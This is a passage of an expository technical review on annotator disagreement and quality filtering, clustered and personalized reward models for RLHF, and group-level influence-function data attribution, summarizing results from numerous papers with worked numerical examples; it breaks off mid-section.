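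Recovering a small group's opinions takes many more labels per item. When the minority was 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its opinions with 92% accuracy. At 10%, the same accuracy would have taken more than 15. With five labels per item and a 20% minority, a third of items have no minority annotator, so recruiting more people from small groups works better than simply collecting more labels.

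The simulation favours Ivey and colleagues' model because everyone in a group shares the same opinion, as the model assumes. If the groups were men and women, a woman who disagreed with most women would still look careless. On real ratings by people of known age, race, sex and education, the method improved predictions of what each group found polite but did not significantly improve or worsen predictions of what each group found offensive. Ivey and colleagues think there may be little systematic difference between these groups in the offensiveness ratings.

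Apparent differences between groups can also be due to chance. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) proposes a statistic that uses all the comments in a dataset to distinguish real disagreement between groups from chance. It finds that 20 annotators are usually enough to attribute disagreement to a group, but that the attribution would not be perfectly reliable even with unlimited data.

### Who the filters remove

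Many developers go further than weighting and remove the annotators with the lowest scores. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) studied which annotators this removes. They needed datasets that still contained known spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable. One has ratings of harmful language from 123 annotators, 19 of them spammers, and the other is a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers. The spam labels came from quality checks that used several kinds of evidence, and some may be wrong.

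They ranked annotators by MACE, by average kappa and by CrowdTruth, which scores agreement with other annotators but allows for ambiguous items. Then they removed the lowest scorers, a few at a time. On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than keeping everyone, which is correct for about 81% of them. On the harmful language data, removing the bottom few per cent by MACE or kappa helped slightly. Beyond about 5%, every method moved the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators, and the filters often removed people who disagreed with the others rather than spammers.

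Fleisig and colleagues found that spammers' behavior helps explain why the filters failed. Most spammers were indistinguishable from genuine annotators, and the recognizable ones tended to repeat the same answer. The filters worked well on artificial spammers who clicked at random, but someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with others fairly often and can outscore a thoughtful dissenter. These annotators had all labelled every item, up to 350 each, so a lack of data did not cause the failure. With only a dozen labels per person, the scores would be even noisier.

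Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, counted how many annotators from each political party were removed by quality filtering. In ratings of toxic comments, where each person had judged a batch of 20 alongside four others, a low CrowdTruth cutoff removed 12 Republicans, 3 Democrats and 2 Independents. In another dataset it removed eight or nine of each. Whether Republicans in the first dataset were more likely to be removed depends on how many took part. After the removals, a measure of agreement among Republicans rose from 0.19 to 0.31 while the figure for Democrats barely changed, so the filtered data alone would make Republicans look more united than they were.

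Some selection happens before any labelling. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build language models, reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for a 2022 project and screened them mainly on whether they agreed with the developers about which content was sensitive and which replies were better. People who fail such a test contribute no labels, so later analysis cannot recover their views.

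### Better evidence of carelessness

The case for filtering annotators is still strong. Spammers made up 15% and 19% of the annotators in Fleisig and colleagues' two datasets, and keeping everyone gives spammers' answers the same weight as considered opinions. Estimating annotators' reliability helps when items have a right answer. In Phrase Detectives, it reduced the share of wrong labels from 12% with majority voting to 6%.

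For matters of opinion, a fairer test is whether annotators are consistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines this for ratings of harmfulness, which developers use to train chatbots. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and ideological differences explained little or none of the inconsistency, so this filter is less likely than an agreement score to remove a particular group. But it favours higher harm ratings, because consistent annotators tended to rate content as more harmful (the correlation between inconsistency and average rating was −0.65). It is unclear whether training on the filtered ratings produces better models. Self-consistency would also miss the fixed-answer spammers that Fleisig and colleagues found, since someone who calls everything harmful is perfectly consistent.

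They recommend adding evidence such as how long people spend on each item and how they answer test questions with unambiguous answers. Test questions work even for people who have labelled very little. Suppose careful annotators get 95% of two-choice test questions right, and random clickers get half. Requiring four correct answers out of five would exclude 81% of the clickers and only 2% of the careful annotators. If one choice is correct for three of the questions and the other for two, the rule also excludes everyone who always gives the same answer.

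Whoever decides which questions are unambiguous can exclude annotators for their opinions as well as for carelessness. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting how datasets get their labels, gives an example where this was deliberate. The researchers recruited people with experience of online harassment and rejected anyone who did not mark several plainly toxic tweets as toxic, because they did not want the views of people who take part in hateful communities. Users of that dataset can read whose judgments it contains and disagree with the choice, whereas an agreement score can exclude the same people, and others, without anyone having decided to.

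## Training AI models on the preferences of groups

Developers also use annotators' judgments to train chatbots. Much of the data consists of *preference pairs*, each with a prompt, two answers and one person's choice between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of ratings and choices by 1,500 people in 75 countries. A participant asked who the South African president was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma", another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and the participant preferred the second.

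Most people who know the facts would agree on the answer to a factual question, but they often want different answers on matters of taste or politics. Each person also supplies few choices between answers. *EXACT* (2026) reports about 20 per person in the PRISM dataset. A developer therefore has to decide whose choices to combine.

### From choices to rewards

A *reward model* gives every answer a score r. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

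probability of choosing A over B = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Fitting means finding the scores that make people's choices most probable. In a simple version, a language model converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers (4,096 for Mistral 7B), and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to all of them changes nothing.

The developer then trains the chatbot to maximize

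average reward − τ × (distance from the original model)

where τ sets the penalty for changing the chatbot too much. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose 70% of people always prefer answer A and 30% always prefer B. A single reward model scores A higher than B by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 for everyone, including the 30% who want B. If the original chatbot gave both answers equally often and τ is 1, the trained chatbot gives A 70% of the time. If τ is 0.1, it gives A about 4,800 times as often as B.

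The same advantage of 0.85 would result if everybody leaned slightly toward A and chose it 70% of the time. Fang, Han and colleagues point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. Their model gives each answer a spread as well as an average reward. Choices between pairs cannot determine both, because doubling every average and every spread leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The researchers therefore add rough labels for whether an answer meets a low and a high standard of quality. A large spread indicates that people disagree about an answer, but not which people want it.

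### One reward model, thousands or a few

| Reward models | Bias | Variance | People they serve badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everybody | Large for anyone unlike the majority | Very small | Minorities, however much data they supply |
| One per person | Little | Very large | Anyone with few choices, in unpredictable ways |
| One per cluster | Depends on how much members differ | Small if clusters are large | Unusual members, and people in the wrong cluster |

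Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put a lower limit on the bias of a single reward model. The distance between its parameters and those that fit a particular group is at least

ε(1 − η)/(4D)

where η is the group's share of the population, D caps the size of the numbers that describe an answer, and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. More data of the same kind cannot reduce this error. For equally distinctive groups, the limit is more than twice as high for a 30% minority as for a 70% majority.

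They also trained single reward models on the choices of two simulated groups, mixed in different proportions. The last column of the table shows accuracy weighted by group size.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

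When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss. As in Efron's "Clemente problem", the overall accuracy did not reveal this error. It was about the same as with equal groups, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the problem.

Training a separate model for each person mostly replaces this bias with noise. *EXACT* reports that personal reward models for ten PRISM users, with about 20 pairs each, were right 49.6%, 54.8% and 58.9% of the time when built on three language models. Guessing would score 50%. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained one model on the pooled PRISM choices, and it was right 64% of the time for people outside the training data. The two tests used different pairs, so the comparison is rough.

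Clusters are a compromise. In the example with answers A and B, two correct clusters give everyone the answer they want, because one reward model favours A and the other favours B. But someone in the wrong cluster gets the other answer. If a random tenth of people are misplaced, 10% get the wrong answer, compared with 30% under the single model. However, seven in ten of the misplaced people prefer A, and the single model would have served them correctly.

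When there is little data on each person, it is realistic for a tenth of people to be placed in the wrong cluster. Only questions on which the clusters disagree help to place a person. Suppose two clusters disagree on a fifth of questions, and people choose their own cluster's favourite answer 80% of the time. Twenty choices from one person then include about four useful ones. Assigning each person to the cluster that matches most of those four choices, with a coin toss for ties, puts about 10% of people in the wrong cluster.

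### Assigning people and refitting the models

The usual algorithm alternates between assigning people to clusters and fitting the clusters' reward models, much as Dawid and Skene's method alternates between true labels and error tables:

1. Start with a rough reward model for each cluster.
2. For each person, multiply together the probabilities that a model gives to that person's choices. Do this for every model, and assign the person to the one with the highest product.
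3. Refit each model to the preference pairs of its members.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

If one cluster's model gives a person's three choices probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, their product is 0.336. If another cluster's model gives them 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, the product is 0.084, so the person joins the first cluster.

Chakraborty and colleagues tried this on 60 simulated people, split evenly between two sets of preferences, and the algorithm had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 simulated the people from written descriptions of their tastes, so these clusters were probably much more distinct than real ones.

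Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, proved error bounds for clustered reward models. As the number of clusters grows, the variance term in the bounds rises and the bias term falls. Variance rises because each model has less data. If 1,500 people make 20 choices each, a single model is trained on 30,000 choices, a model for each of ten equal clusters on 3,000, and a personal model on 20. Bias falls because members of smaller clusters can be more alike. A developer cannot work out how many clusters to use from the bounds alone, since that depends on how much people differ. Park and colleagues also derived a bound for new users, but their clustering experiment had only five workers and two clusters.

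In January 2026, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha published a slightly larger test on real people, *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*. It used 21 annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained a small language model to learn rewards along with a list of 16 numbers for each annotator, then divided the annotators into two clusters by the similarity of their lists. A single reward model for all the annotators correctly predicted 52.1% of held-back choices, while the models for the two clusters predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. The paper gives no error bars for these small gains, and all three models were barely more accurate than guessing. Shashidhar and colleagues call the work preliminary.

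It is also doubtful that the clusters were real. In a version with eight numbers per annotator, the highest listed similarity is 0.80, on a scale from −1 to 1. Among 21 lists of eight random numbers, about one pair would be that similar by chance. With 16 numbers per annotator, the highest listed similarity for these annotators is 0.45, for a different pair. The Reddit data are a poor test of pooling in any case, because few of the annotators lack data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) counts 40 annotators with at least 50 preference pairs, and they average about 3,750 each.

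Other work examines how to form the clusters. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) treats the number of clusters as unknown and uses a threshold to decide which users to connect. This threshold is hard to choose, because a lenient one merges people who differ and a strict one leaves too little data in each cluster. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) compares the alternating algorithm with methods that fit a model for each person before clustering. For 30 users with 50 choices each, alternating produced tighter and better separated clusters, and it kept this advantage as the number of clusters grew, though tight clusters can still group people incorrectly. Fitting each person first carries the noise in the individual models into the clusters.

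### One chatbot for several clusters

A developer who wants a single chatbot still has to combine the clusters' reward models. Chakraborty and colleagues propose choosing the chatbot that maximizes

the lowest average reward of any group − τ × (distance from the original model)

In one test, 80% of the simulated people wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A chatbot trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews that were too long, while one trained with the new objective wrote reviews that were positive and short. In a test on other simulated preferences, GPT-4 compared each trained chatbot's answers with those of the untrained one. The minority's win rate was 60% with the new objective and 45% with a single reward trained on a 10-to-1 mix. The majority's win rates were 57.5% and 55%, respectively. The test used only 50 prompts, so chance could easily move each figure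 by seven points.

Short, positive reviews can satisfy both groups, but no answer can do so when one group wants A and the other wants B. If the two groups' rewards mirror each other, and the original chatbot gave both answers equally often, the objective leads it to keep doing so, whether the minority is 30% of people or 1%. A cluster of spammers would have the same influence as any other group. The objective also compares rewards between groups, but preference pairs alone don't provide enough information to do this. Adding a constant to one group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change which group has the lowest average reward.

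### New users and partial pooling

Some people fall between clusters. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) and *LoRe* (2025) describe methods that learn a few shared reward functions and give each person a mixture of them:

reward for one person = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_K·R_K

Assigning each user to a single cluster is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. For a new user, the developer estimates only K weights instead of a whole reward model.

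*LoRe* includes a test on PRISM with 643 people in the training data and 643 new people, who had fewer than four examples each on average. A rival method, VPL, did well for people in the training data but much worse for new ones, as a high-variance method would. Across the datasets in the study, LoRe's accuracy for new users rose steadily as they supplied more examples. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) explores using one model to infer a new person's rewards directly from a few examples.

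PRISM has limits as a test of such methods. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* notes that PRISM's participants did not respond to the same prompts, which makes it hard to separate differences in taste from differences in topic. No participant supplied more than 50 examples, which *Drift* (2025) considers too few to build a reliable reward model for evaluation. With ten held-back choices per person, the measured accuracy for one person has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so these tests can show an average gain without showing which individuals benefit.

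Raj applied the partial pooling used for the baseball players to PRISM's ratings, which run from 0 to 100. Some people rate everything highly, and others use only part of the scale. Raj's method keeps one reward model for everybody but converts its scores separately for each person:

rating = slope × reward + offset

It estimates each person's slope and offset from that person's own ratings, then shrinks both toward the population average. The table gives the root mean squared error on held-back ratings from 1,394 people.

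| Slope and offset | Error in points |
|---|---|
| The same for everybody | 25.52 |
| Separate for each person | 23.73 |
| Partly pooled | 23.33 |

Offsets have a variance of about 116 across people, while the noise in a single rating has a variance of about 552, so a person's own offset gets half the weight after about five ratings. Partial pooling needed five ratings to beat a common slope and offset, and separate estimates needed 20 to match them. With about three ratings, partial pooling did worse than the common slope and offset. The ideal weights would not do worse on average, so the likely cause is error in estimating the weights.

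Raj reports that the method helped 71.9% of people and hurt 28.1%, apparently compared with using a common slope and offset. If the people with few ratings come mainly from under-represented groups, the method moves those groups' estimates toward the majority's, so Raj recommends checking its effect on minorities.

None of this helps the 30% who prefer B. As long as a person's slope is positive, the answer with the higher reward also gets the higher predicted rating, and accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with or without the method. The method mainly learns that some people give higher ratings than others. Most of the gain came from the offsets, and that part of the gain appeared even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information.

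Pulling a person's estimate toward those of similar people seems to work better than pulling it toward everyone's. In a stricter test that held back whole conversations, Raj's method reduced the error by 5.9%. A method called P-GenRM, which groups people around learned *prototypes*, reduced it by 8.1%, though it needs extra computation each time someone uses it. Demographic groups would not be an adequate substitute, at least for differences in how people use the scale. Of the six characteristics Raj tested, including age, education and political orientation, only gender was clearly related to the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

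### Choices that reveal no stable preference

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues object that all these methods treat people's answers as preferences. They argue that some people answer without having an opinion, form one on the spot, or understand the question differently. For example, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The same researchers' filter for inconsistent harm ratings changed many majority verdicts.

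Clustering can turn this noise into apparent groups. If 100 people each toss a coin to choose between A and B, the algorithm can separate those who chose A from those who chose B, and a reward model for each cluster will fit perfectly. If they tossed again, about half would switch. Repeating questions helps distinguish real groups from noise. If 70% of people always prefer A and 30% always prefer B, everyone gives the same answer twice. If everyone instead chooses A 70% of the time, only 58% of people give the same answer twice, and a single reward model is right for all of them.

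One reply is that unstable choices still contain information. Someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, which a Bradley–Terry model can represent as an advantage of ln 3 (about 1.1). Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for opinions that people form on the spot, but not when people have no opinion or when something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers, affects the choice. People who always pick the first answer would be easy to mistake for a group with shared tastes. Ghafouri and colleagues think personalization may be appropriate when people's values differ, but they recommend improving the question when people have understood it differently.

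### When several answers are acceptable

People may also choose differently between two answers that they would all accept. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge each answer separately instead of choosing a winner. Three participants judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, more than one answer was each acceptable to at least two of the three participants. One of the paper's examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

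Chua and colleagues argue that training toward a single winner discards answers that are valid from another cultural or historical point of view. Their finding that 79% of prompts had more than one answer with majority support is weak evidence for this. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting that share at random would have produced a figure of about 80%. Participants' written reasons are better evidence that some of the rejected answers reflected coherent points of view.

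A reward model scores every answer, so a chatbot trained on it doesn't have to discard the runner-up. How often it gives the runner-up depends on how hard the developer pushes for reward, with a lower τ meaning a harder push. If A's advantage is only 0.1 and the chatbot started with both answers equally likely, it gives B 48% of the time when τ is 1, 27% when τ is 0.1 and almost never when τ is 0.01. Asking people which answers are acceptable can make clustering unnecessary. If 95% of people accept a third answer that is nobody's favourite, a single chatbot can give it to everyone.

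Whether a developer should preserve disagreement among annotators depends on why their choices count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may apply the designers' judgment to new cases, supply evidence about facts or community opinion, or have some authority to decide how the chatbot behaves because they represent the public. If they are applying the designers' judgment, disagreement is mostly noise, and a single reward model makes sense. But a developer who treats them as representatives of the public needs to justify averaging away a minority's preferences.

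Coyne recommends separating the qualities that annotators judge and treating each as suits it. A developer could then use one reward model for factual accuracy and several for style. In the PRISM example, someone might choose "Jacob Zuma" because they like short answers. A cluster of such people should get the correct name without extra sentences.

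## Tracing a model's behaviour to groups of training examples

A developer who finds a fault in a chatbot may want to know which training examples caused it. *Data attribution* estimates how much a training example, or a group of them, changed a model's behaviour. The individual here is one training example among thousands or billions, and its effect is usually too small to measure. Some researchers therefore score similar examples together. This is faster and sometimes more accurate, but every example in a group gets the same score.

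### Leaving one example out

The direct approach is to train the model with and without an example and compare the results. Training is partly random, because the computer shuffles the examples and often picks the model's starting values at random, so two models trained on the same data will differ. *Leave-one-out influence* averages over this randomness:

influence = average test loss without the example − average test loss with it

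The *loss* measures how badly the model does, so helpful examples have a positive influence and harmful ones a negative influence.

Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, argue that removing one training example out of billions is unlikely to cause a statistically significant change in a model's behaviour. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much results vary when a model is retrained on the same data. They took 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 labelled photographs, and trained an image classifier 40 times on each half. For the median test image, retraining on the same half caused 3.43 times as much variance as switching to a different half. The ratio was lower for two language models that started from pretrained versions, at 0.19 for BERT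 and 0.39 for GPT-2.

Switching halves replaces thousands of examples at once, so the effect of a single example is far smaller. If the effects of n examples simply add up, switching halves produces a variance about n/4 times that of the individual effects. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the training noise is then about 200 times that of the effects. It would take about 86,000 training runs with an example, and as many without it, to bring the standard error of the comparison down to the size of a typical effect. (Some examples matter much more than that.)

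A group's effect is easier to measure than a single example's. If 64 examples have equal effects in the same direction, their joint effect is 64 times as large as one example's, and the number of runs needed on each side of the comparison falls by a factor of 64², to about 21. In a random group, helpful and harmful effects partly cancel, so the joint effect is typically only eight times as large, and the comparison still takes about 1,300 runs on each side.

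Two training examples can have the same average effect across training runs but matter differently to a developer. In *f-INE* (2025), Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues imagine two harmful examples. Removing the first raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run, and removing the second raises it by one point in one run out of ten. Someone who will train once should remove the first, while someone who will train many times and keep the best model should remove the second. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) generalizes this by studying how an example changes the whole range of models that training might produce. *MAGIC* (2025) instead holds the randomness fixed, so that a model's output changes only when the data change. This suits investigating one particular model better than choosing data for the next one.

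### The influence-function formula

Nobody can retrain a large model thousands of times for every example, so most methods estimate the effect from a single trained model. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over n examples as small as possible. The *gradient* of an example's loss, ∇ℓ, records how that loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Removing one example upsets the balance, and the parameters shift until the remaining gradients cancel again:

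shift in parameters ≈ (1/n)·H⁻¹∇ℓ

H, the *Hessian*, describes how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters move. Where the curve is steep, a small shift restores the balance. Multiplying the shift by ∇f, the gradient of the test loss, gives the *influence function*:

influence ≈ (1/n)·∇f·H⁻¹∇ℓ

To estimate the effect of removing a whole group, the formula uses the sum of the group's gradients in place of ∇ℓ. The other terms stay the same, so the group's influence is the sum of its members' influences. This holds only to first order, because the formula keeps H fixed, although removing data changes it, and treats the test loss as linear in the model's parameters.

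For example, a model might estimate the average of 100 numbers. If the average is 10 and 25 of the numbers are 14, the formula predicts that removing one 14 lowers the average by (14 − 10)/100, or 0.04, so removing all 25 should lower it by 1. The other 75 numbers average 8.67, so the average actually falls by 1.33. The prediction is too small because the formula still divides by 100 when only 75 numbers remain.

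### When the sum is wrong

For simple models, summing the estimated influence of each example in a group often ranks groups well even when it gets the size of their effects wrong. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested this method with logistic regression on five datasets. From each dataset they built 1,700 groups of similar examples, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, although the predictions were usually too small.

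They also show why this need not hold. Suppose a group consists of identical copies of one example. To a close approximation,

actual effect = predicted effect/(1 − h)

where h is the share of the model's information about that kind of example that comes from the copies. If h is 10%, the actual effect is 1.1 times the prediction. If h is 90%, it is ten times the prediction, because almost nothing in the remaining data can replace what the copies taught the model. Two groups with the same predicted influence can therefore have very different effects. On artificial data, Koh and colleagues even constructed groups for which the prediction had the wrong sign.

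Groups also occur naturally, such as when one person writes many examples. For MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of each worker's examples ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 across genres of text. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence. Workers who improved the model's performance on some genres made it worse on others, so a single score for each worker would leave out much of what they contributed.

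Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add a correction to the plain sum that is proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the group's share of the data. The factor is about 0.01 for a group with 1% of the data and 1 for a group with half of it. In logistic regression on the MNIST handwritten digits, the correction almost always improved the correlation with retraining by more than 40% when they removed over 36% of the data. It barely helped with a small neural network, where neither the plain sum nor the corrected sum correlated significantly with retraining.

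A newer correction looks at how examples jointly affect the test loss. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, estimate the effect of removing a group as

sum of influences + (1/2n²) × (sum of κ over all pairs of members)

Here κ is positive if two examples change the model in similar ways and negative if they change it in opposite ways. The sum counts each pair in both orders and each example with itself. The correction matters most for near-duplicates. Each may look valuable alone, but adding both to the training data helps little more than adding one, so the plain sum counts the same benefit twice. In six tests on groups of similar examples, some with neural networks, the extra term raised the rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining by up to 0.67.

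### One score for each group

Adding up individual influences still requires computing a gradient for every example. *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, the method Ley and colleagues propose, sorts the examples into groups first and computes one gradient for each group. Each group's gradient takes about as long to compute as a single example's, provided the whole group fits into memory at once.

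They applied the method to several attribution techniques. *TracIn* leaves H out of the formula and measures how well two gradients align. The *Fisher* version estimates H from the gradients themselves, and *LiSSA* approximates H⁻¹ in repeated steps. Grouping made attribution up to 10 to 50 times faster, depending on the setting. With TracIn on MNIST, the time fell from 208 seconds for single examples to 18 for groups of 16 and 6 for groups of 256. LiSSA gained much less on CIFAR-10, where the time fell from 835 seconds to 447, because most of its computation goes into approximating H⁻¹.

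Ley and colleagues compared four ways to form the groups:

- at random
- by the similarity of the raw data
- by the similarity of the trained model's internal representations of the examples
- by the similarity of the examples' gradients at the model's last hidden layer

To compare the grouping methods, the researchers removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores and retrained the model. If the scores are right, accuracy should fall sharply. Gradient groups did best across the datasets, and on MNIST they did about as well as individual scores.

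Random groups failed because their members had little in common. In the top-scoring random groups of 64, about half the examples had positive individual scores and half negative, while the top gradient group contained only positive ones. Some mixing is inevitable in random groups. MNIST divides into about 940 groups of 64, and if individual scores were normally distributed around zero, about two thirds of the scores in the top random group would be positive. The observed split was closer to half, which suggests that a few extreme examples put these groups at the top even though dozens of the other members were ordinary or harmful.

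Giving each group one influence score pools its examples completely. Random grouping leaves nearly all the variation in influence within groups, whereas grouping by gradient moves most of it between groups. Examples with similar gradients have similar influences because the gradient is the only part of the formula that differs between examples. Texts about the same subject may not have similar gradients. In *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, a study of language-model training, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that influence varied less within clusters formed by predicted influence than within clusters formed by meaning.

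### Group size and wrong labels

Ley and colleagues also tested whether group scores help find mistakes in the data. They changed some training labels at random, scored the groups and checked the labels in order, starting with the lowest-scoring group. The table gives the area under the curve that plots the share of wrong labels found against the share of examples checked. Checking in random order would give 0.5. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and the task in HELOC is to predict whether a borrower will default.

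| Dataset and method | Single examples | Groups of 4 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 | Groups of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, TracIn | 0.637 | 0.646 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.529 |
| QNLI, Fisher | 0.667 | 0.695 | 0.684 | 0.605 | 0.508 |
| CIFAR-10, TracIn | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.704 | 0.705 | 0.707 |
| CIFAR-10, LiSSA | 0.656 | 0.657 | 0.661 | 0.678 | 0.685 |
| CIFAR-10, Fisher | 0.630 | 0.614 | 0.602 | 0.573 | 0.569 |
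| HELOC, Fisher | 0.604 | 0.582 | 0.552 | 0.495 | 0.510 |

The first two rows show the expected tradeoff. Small groups average out some of the noise, but large groups mix wrong labels with correct ones until the scores are nearly useless. In the next two rows, detection kept improving up to groups of 256, though the gain for TracIn is so small that it could be due to chance. In the last two rows, even groups of four did worse than single examples.

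The same grouping method on the same photographs helped TracIn and LiSSA but hurt the Fisher version. One difference is that grouping examples in TracIn only adds up their individual scores, whereas the Fisher version also has to estimate H from group gradients instead of individual ones. This estimate is likely to get worse as the groups grow.

MNIST's sudden drop between group sizes of 64 and 256 may be due to the number of mislabelled examples that share the same mistake. At the last hidden layer, an example's gradient depends only on the gap between its label and the model's prediction, so a 7 labelled "1" has a different gradient from a 3 labelled "8". Ten digits allow 90 kinds of mislabelling. If a tenth of the 60,000 labels were wrong, there would be about 67 mistakes of each kind, enough to fill a group of 64 but not one of 256. This cannot be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10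 also has ten classes and TracIn shows no such drop there.

### Clean examples in a flagged group

Suppose mislabelled examples score 1 point lower than clean ones on average, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. A mislabelled example then scores below a clean one only 64% of the time. Averaging over 16 examples reduces that standard deviation to 0.5, so a group of 16 mislabelled examples would score below a group of 16 clean ones 92% of the time. If only half the group is mislabelled, the figure is 76%, and a developer who deletes the group loses eight clean examples along with the eight mislabelled ones. A group with only two wrong labels would score just 0.125 below a clean group on average, so its mistakes would probably go unnoticed.

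The correctly labelled examples most likely to be deleted with a flagged group are the unusual ones, which may be the only examples of their kind. If the model mistakes a badly written 1 for a 7, the example has the same gradient as a 7 mislabelled as a 1, so the two land in the same group. HELOC has only two classes, so the gradients at the last hidden layer reflect only how wrong the prediction was and in which direction. Defaults are hard to predict, so many correctly labelled borrowers look mislabelled, which may be why grouping hurt from the start.

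Partial pooling would barely help the eight clean examples. True scores in the half-mislabelled group have a variance of 0.25 and the noise has a variance of 4, so an example's own score would get a weight of 0.25/4.25, or 6%. A person can supply the missing evidence by checking the 16 labels. In the detection test, the only harm from a clean example in a low-scoring group is the time spent checking it. The harm is greater when a developer filters data automatically.

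### Is it only noise?

Grouping helped most in *pruning*, which aims to discard the least useful data without harming the model. The table shows test accuracy after Ley and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring 75% of examples and retrained. The groups had 256 examples on HELOC and 1,024 on the other datasets.

| Dataset and method | Individual scores | Group scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELOC, TracIn | 47.9% | 71.6% |
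| HELOC, Fisher | 42.5% | 72.6% |
| MNIST, TracIn | 85.8% | 96.1% |
| MNIST, Fisher | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-10, TracIn | 74.4% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Fisher | 86.9% | 87.6% |
| QNLI, TracIn | 46.4% | 83.3% |
| QNLI, Fisher | 75.2% | 82.7% |

The HELOC results do not fit the explanation that grouping helps by averaging out noise. Keeping the top quarter of examples by individual score led to accuracies of 42.5% and 47.9% on a question with two possible answers. If individual scores were pure noise, this would be the same as keeping a random quarter, which should still be enough to train a reasonable model, so something other than noise must have made the selection worse than random.

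The most likely cause is that the highest-scoring examples were too similar. With TracIn, the figure was 47.9% for logistic regression and two different neural networks, and it did not vary between retrainings. This would happen if the selected quarter came almost entirely from one class and every model learned to give all borrowers the same prediction. Heo and colleagues observed this kind of collapse on MNIST. When they selected small training sets by individual influence, most of the examples came from a few digits, and the resulting models did worse than models trained on a random selection.

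They also ran a test to separate the effects of redundancy and noise. They used influence scores to choose 13,534 of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. In one version, they picked the examples with the highest individual scores. In the other, they used the same gradients but marked down candidates that resembled examples already picked. Average performance on seven tasks was 57.3 with individual scores, 63.0 with a random selection and 66.9 with the correction for redundancy. On grade-school mathematics problems, the corresponding scores were 19, 47 and 53. The gradients were equally noisy in both versions, so noise cannot explain the gap between their scores.

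This casts doubt on the pruning results as evidence for group scores. The comparison doesn't include random pruning. Scores for groups of 1,024 may have done well largely because they made the selection more like a random sample, which at least covers every class. The retraining and label-detection tests are better evidence that group scores contain real information.

Grouping also removes only some of the noise in attribution scores. The grouped examples all went through the same training run, so if chance in that run inflates one example's score, it will probably inflate the scores of similar examples too. Averaging scores across several separately trained models reduces this shared noise. Vary and colleagues show that the variance of attribution noise is inversely proportional to the number of models, but each extra model adds to the computation that grouping was meant to reduce.

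### Noise and groups in language models

Noise in the retrained models also makes attribution methods look worse than they are. Researchers usually test a method by the correlation between its predictions and the results of retraining on random subsets. Vary and colleagues give the effect of noise on this correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation/√(1 + λ/R)

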